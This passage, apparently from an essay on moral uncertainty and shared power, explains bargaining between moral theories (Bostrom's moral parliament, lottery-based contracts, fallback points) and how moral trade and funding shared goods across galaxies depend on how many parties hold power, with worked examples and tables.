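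### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have used the same device for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. If the parliament followed the majority, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore all the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates bargain as if each proposal's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, although, unknown to them, the proposal with the most votes always wins.

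In his example, someone gives egoism a probability of 90% and total utilitarianism 10%. The egoist delegates want to remove the 10% risk of losing, so they make concessions on what matters most to the utilitarians. The person might end up giving some money to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise living selfishly. This gets the benefits of a lottery without the danger of an unlucky result. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper by Newberry and Ord, develops the idea and recommends voting with proportional chances.

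The trick works because the delegates are imaginary and can't discover it, but real factions would. If faction A had 40% of the votes and the others had 15% each, A would soon learn that the largest share always wins, and would then have no reason to bargain.

Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory a lottery ticket and let the theories make contracts before the draw. Suppose a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Somebody can block one shaft and save all the animals in it, or block neither, in which case six giraffes and twelve canaries will survive. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

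| Choice | Animals count equally | A canary counts as a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between the shafts | 15 | 7.5 |

Both theories rank blocking neither shaft above the coin toss, though neither ranks it first, so the negotiation settles on it without a draw. (Kaczmarek and colleagues put its value at 16 and 8, but the surviving animals add up to 18 and 9. The conclusion is the same with either pair of figures.)

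When there is nothing to trade between the theories, the lottery is held. If somebody is 90% sure that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 10% sure that it would be right, the lottery gives them a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest that the person could instead choose the option most likely to win the lottery. That is sensible for somebody who has only one decision to make and answers only to themselves. Among factions, the same rule would give everything to the faction with the best odds, and the others would have good reason to complain about losing their chance.

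A draw is not obviously the right fallback between theories either. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt considered three possible fallbacks, or disagreement points: a random dictatorship, the worst available result for each theory, and the result if the person did nothing. Ann and Bob's table shows how much the choice of fallback can matter.

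Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that the result depends on how many decisions the theories negotiate at once. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, which gives most weight to where the money goes, and a common-sense theory, which mostly prioritizes not killing.

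| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories negotiate each decision separately, neither has anything to offer the other, so Jenny tosses a coin both times and the expected value for each theory is 0. If they negotiate both decisions together, each gives way on the one it cares less about and gets 9. The factions should likewise negotiate all the issues together. If they settle the army this year and education the next, they may never discover that A cares mainly about one and B about the other.

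### What people can achieve by sharing power

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade between groups with different moral views is one of the most promising routes to a very good future. If most people want a pleasant society like the best of today's and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they want.

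They argue that concentrated power makes this less likely. The fewer people have power, the smaller the chance that any of them holds the correct moral view, and a view that nobody in power holds can't be part of a trade. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds it. A ruler chosen by lot from the whole population has a 0.1% chance of holding it. If 1,000 people chosen by lot shared power, there would be a 63% chance that at least one held it, though that person would still have to get the others to agree to a trade.

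Their essay also warns that if two groups both want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes, there may be no trade that serves both much better than keeping their own shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a way for such groups to gain a lot if they have even a weak interest in common.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it for something only that person values, such as simulations of themselves, or for something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy put to private use a thousand times as much as one put to shared use. Acting alone, they would all choose the private use. But if they all choose the shared use, each benefits from a million galaxies, which is worth a thousand times as much to them as one galaxy used privately.

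Now suppose they draw a name and the winner gets all the galaxies. If one galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to everyone, the results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Worth to each person |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses their own galaxy privately | 1,000 |
| The winner of a draw uses all the galaxies privately | 1 billion to the winner, nothing to the rest, so 1,000 on average |
| Everyone funds the shared good | 1 million |

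Before the draw, everyone would gain a thousandfold by agreeing to fund the shared good. After it, the winner would lose 99.9% of what they have by funding it, and the other 999,999 people can't offer anything in return. A winner with these preferences therefore has no reason to fund it. People who want the agreement have to make it, and make it binding, before anyone knows who will win.

The gain from negotiating depends on how many parties share power. Five factions would benefit from funding a shared good only if each valued its private good less than five times as much as the shared one. Forethought thinks ratios in the thousands or millions are quite plausible, which is an argument for sharing power among at least that many people.

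It also depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes, however much good the money would do, so an agreement that made the shared good cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it. And if people's private wants have a limit, a single ruler may fund more of the shared good than a whole population would. If everyone insists on half a galaxy for themselves and would give the rest away, a million people would keep half a million galaxies, while a single ruler would keep only half of one.

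A ruler might also fund the shared good because of *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. This is the idea that the universe may contain vast numbers of people who reason alike, so one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. A ruler who funds the shared good can then expect distant counterparts to do the same, and would benefit from what they create. Forethought thinks this could be a powerful motive even for a dictator. But it would move only a ruler who accepted an unusual theory of rational choice and believed enough such people existed.

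Where power is shared, the main obstacle is free-riding. If 999,999 people contribute to the shared good and one person keeps their galaxy, that person gets 999,999 + 1,000, which is 999 more than if they had joined in. Everyone has the same temptation. Governments overcome free-riding with taxes, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could replace them. People might even change their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute.

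Heitzig and Simmons's rule would remove the ordinary temptation to refuse, because a single refusal would trigger the draw and reduce the refuser's expected value from a million to 1,000. But it would also let any one of a million people hold out for special terms. If someone demanded to keep their own galaxy, each of the others would lose just 1 out of a million by agreeing, so they would probably give in. If enough people did this, the agreement would collapse.

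Cooperation may also make people easier to threaten, since someone could extort a whole group by threatening to create something all its members hate. Forethought expects most groups would still gain overall, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could destroy most of the value of the future if bad things count for more than good ones. Finally, people may agree on the wrong thing. If they all want to punish wrongdoers excessively, an evaluator might prefer that they had each kept their own galaxy.
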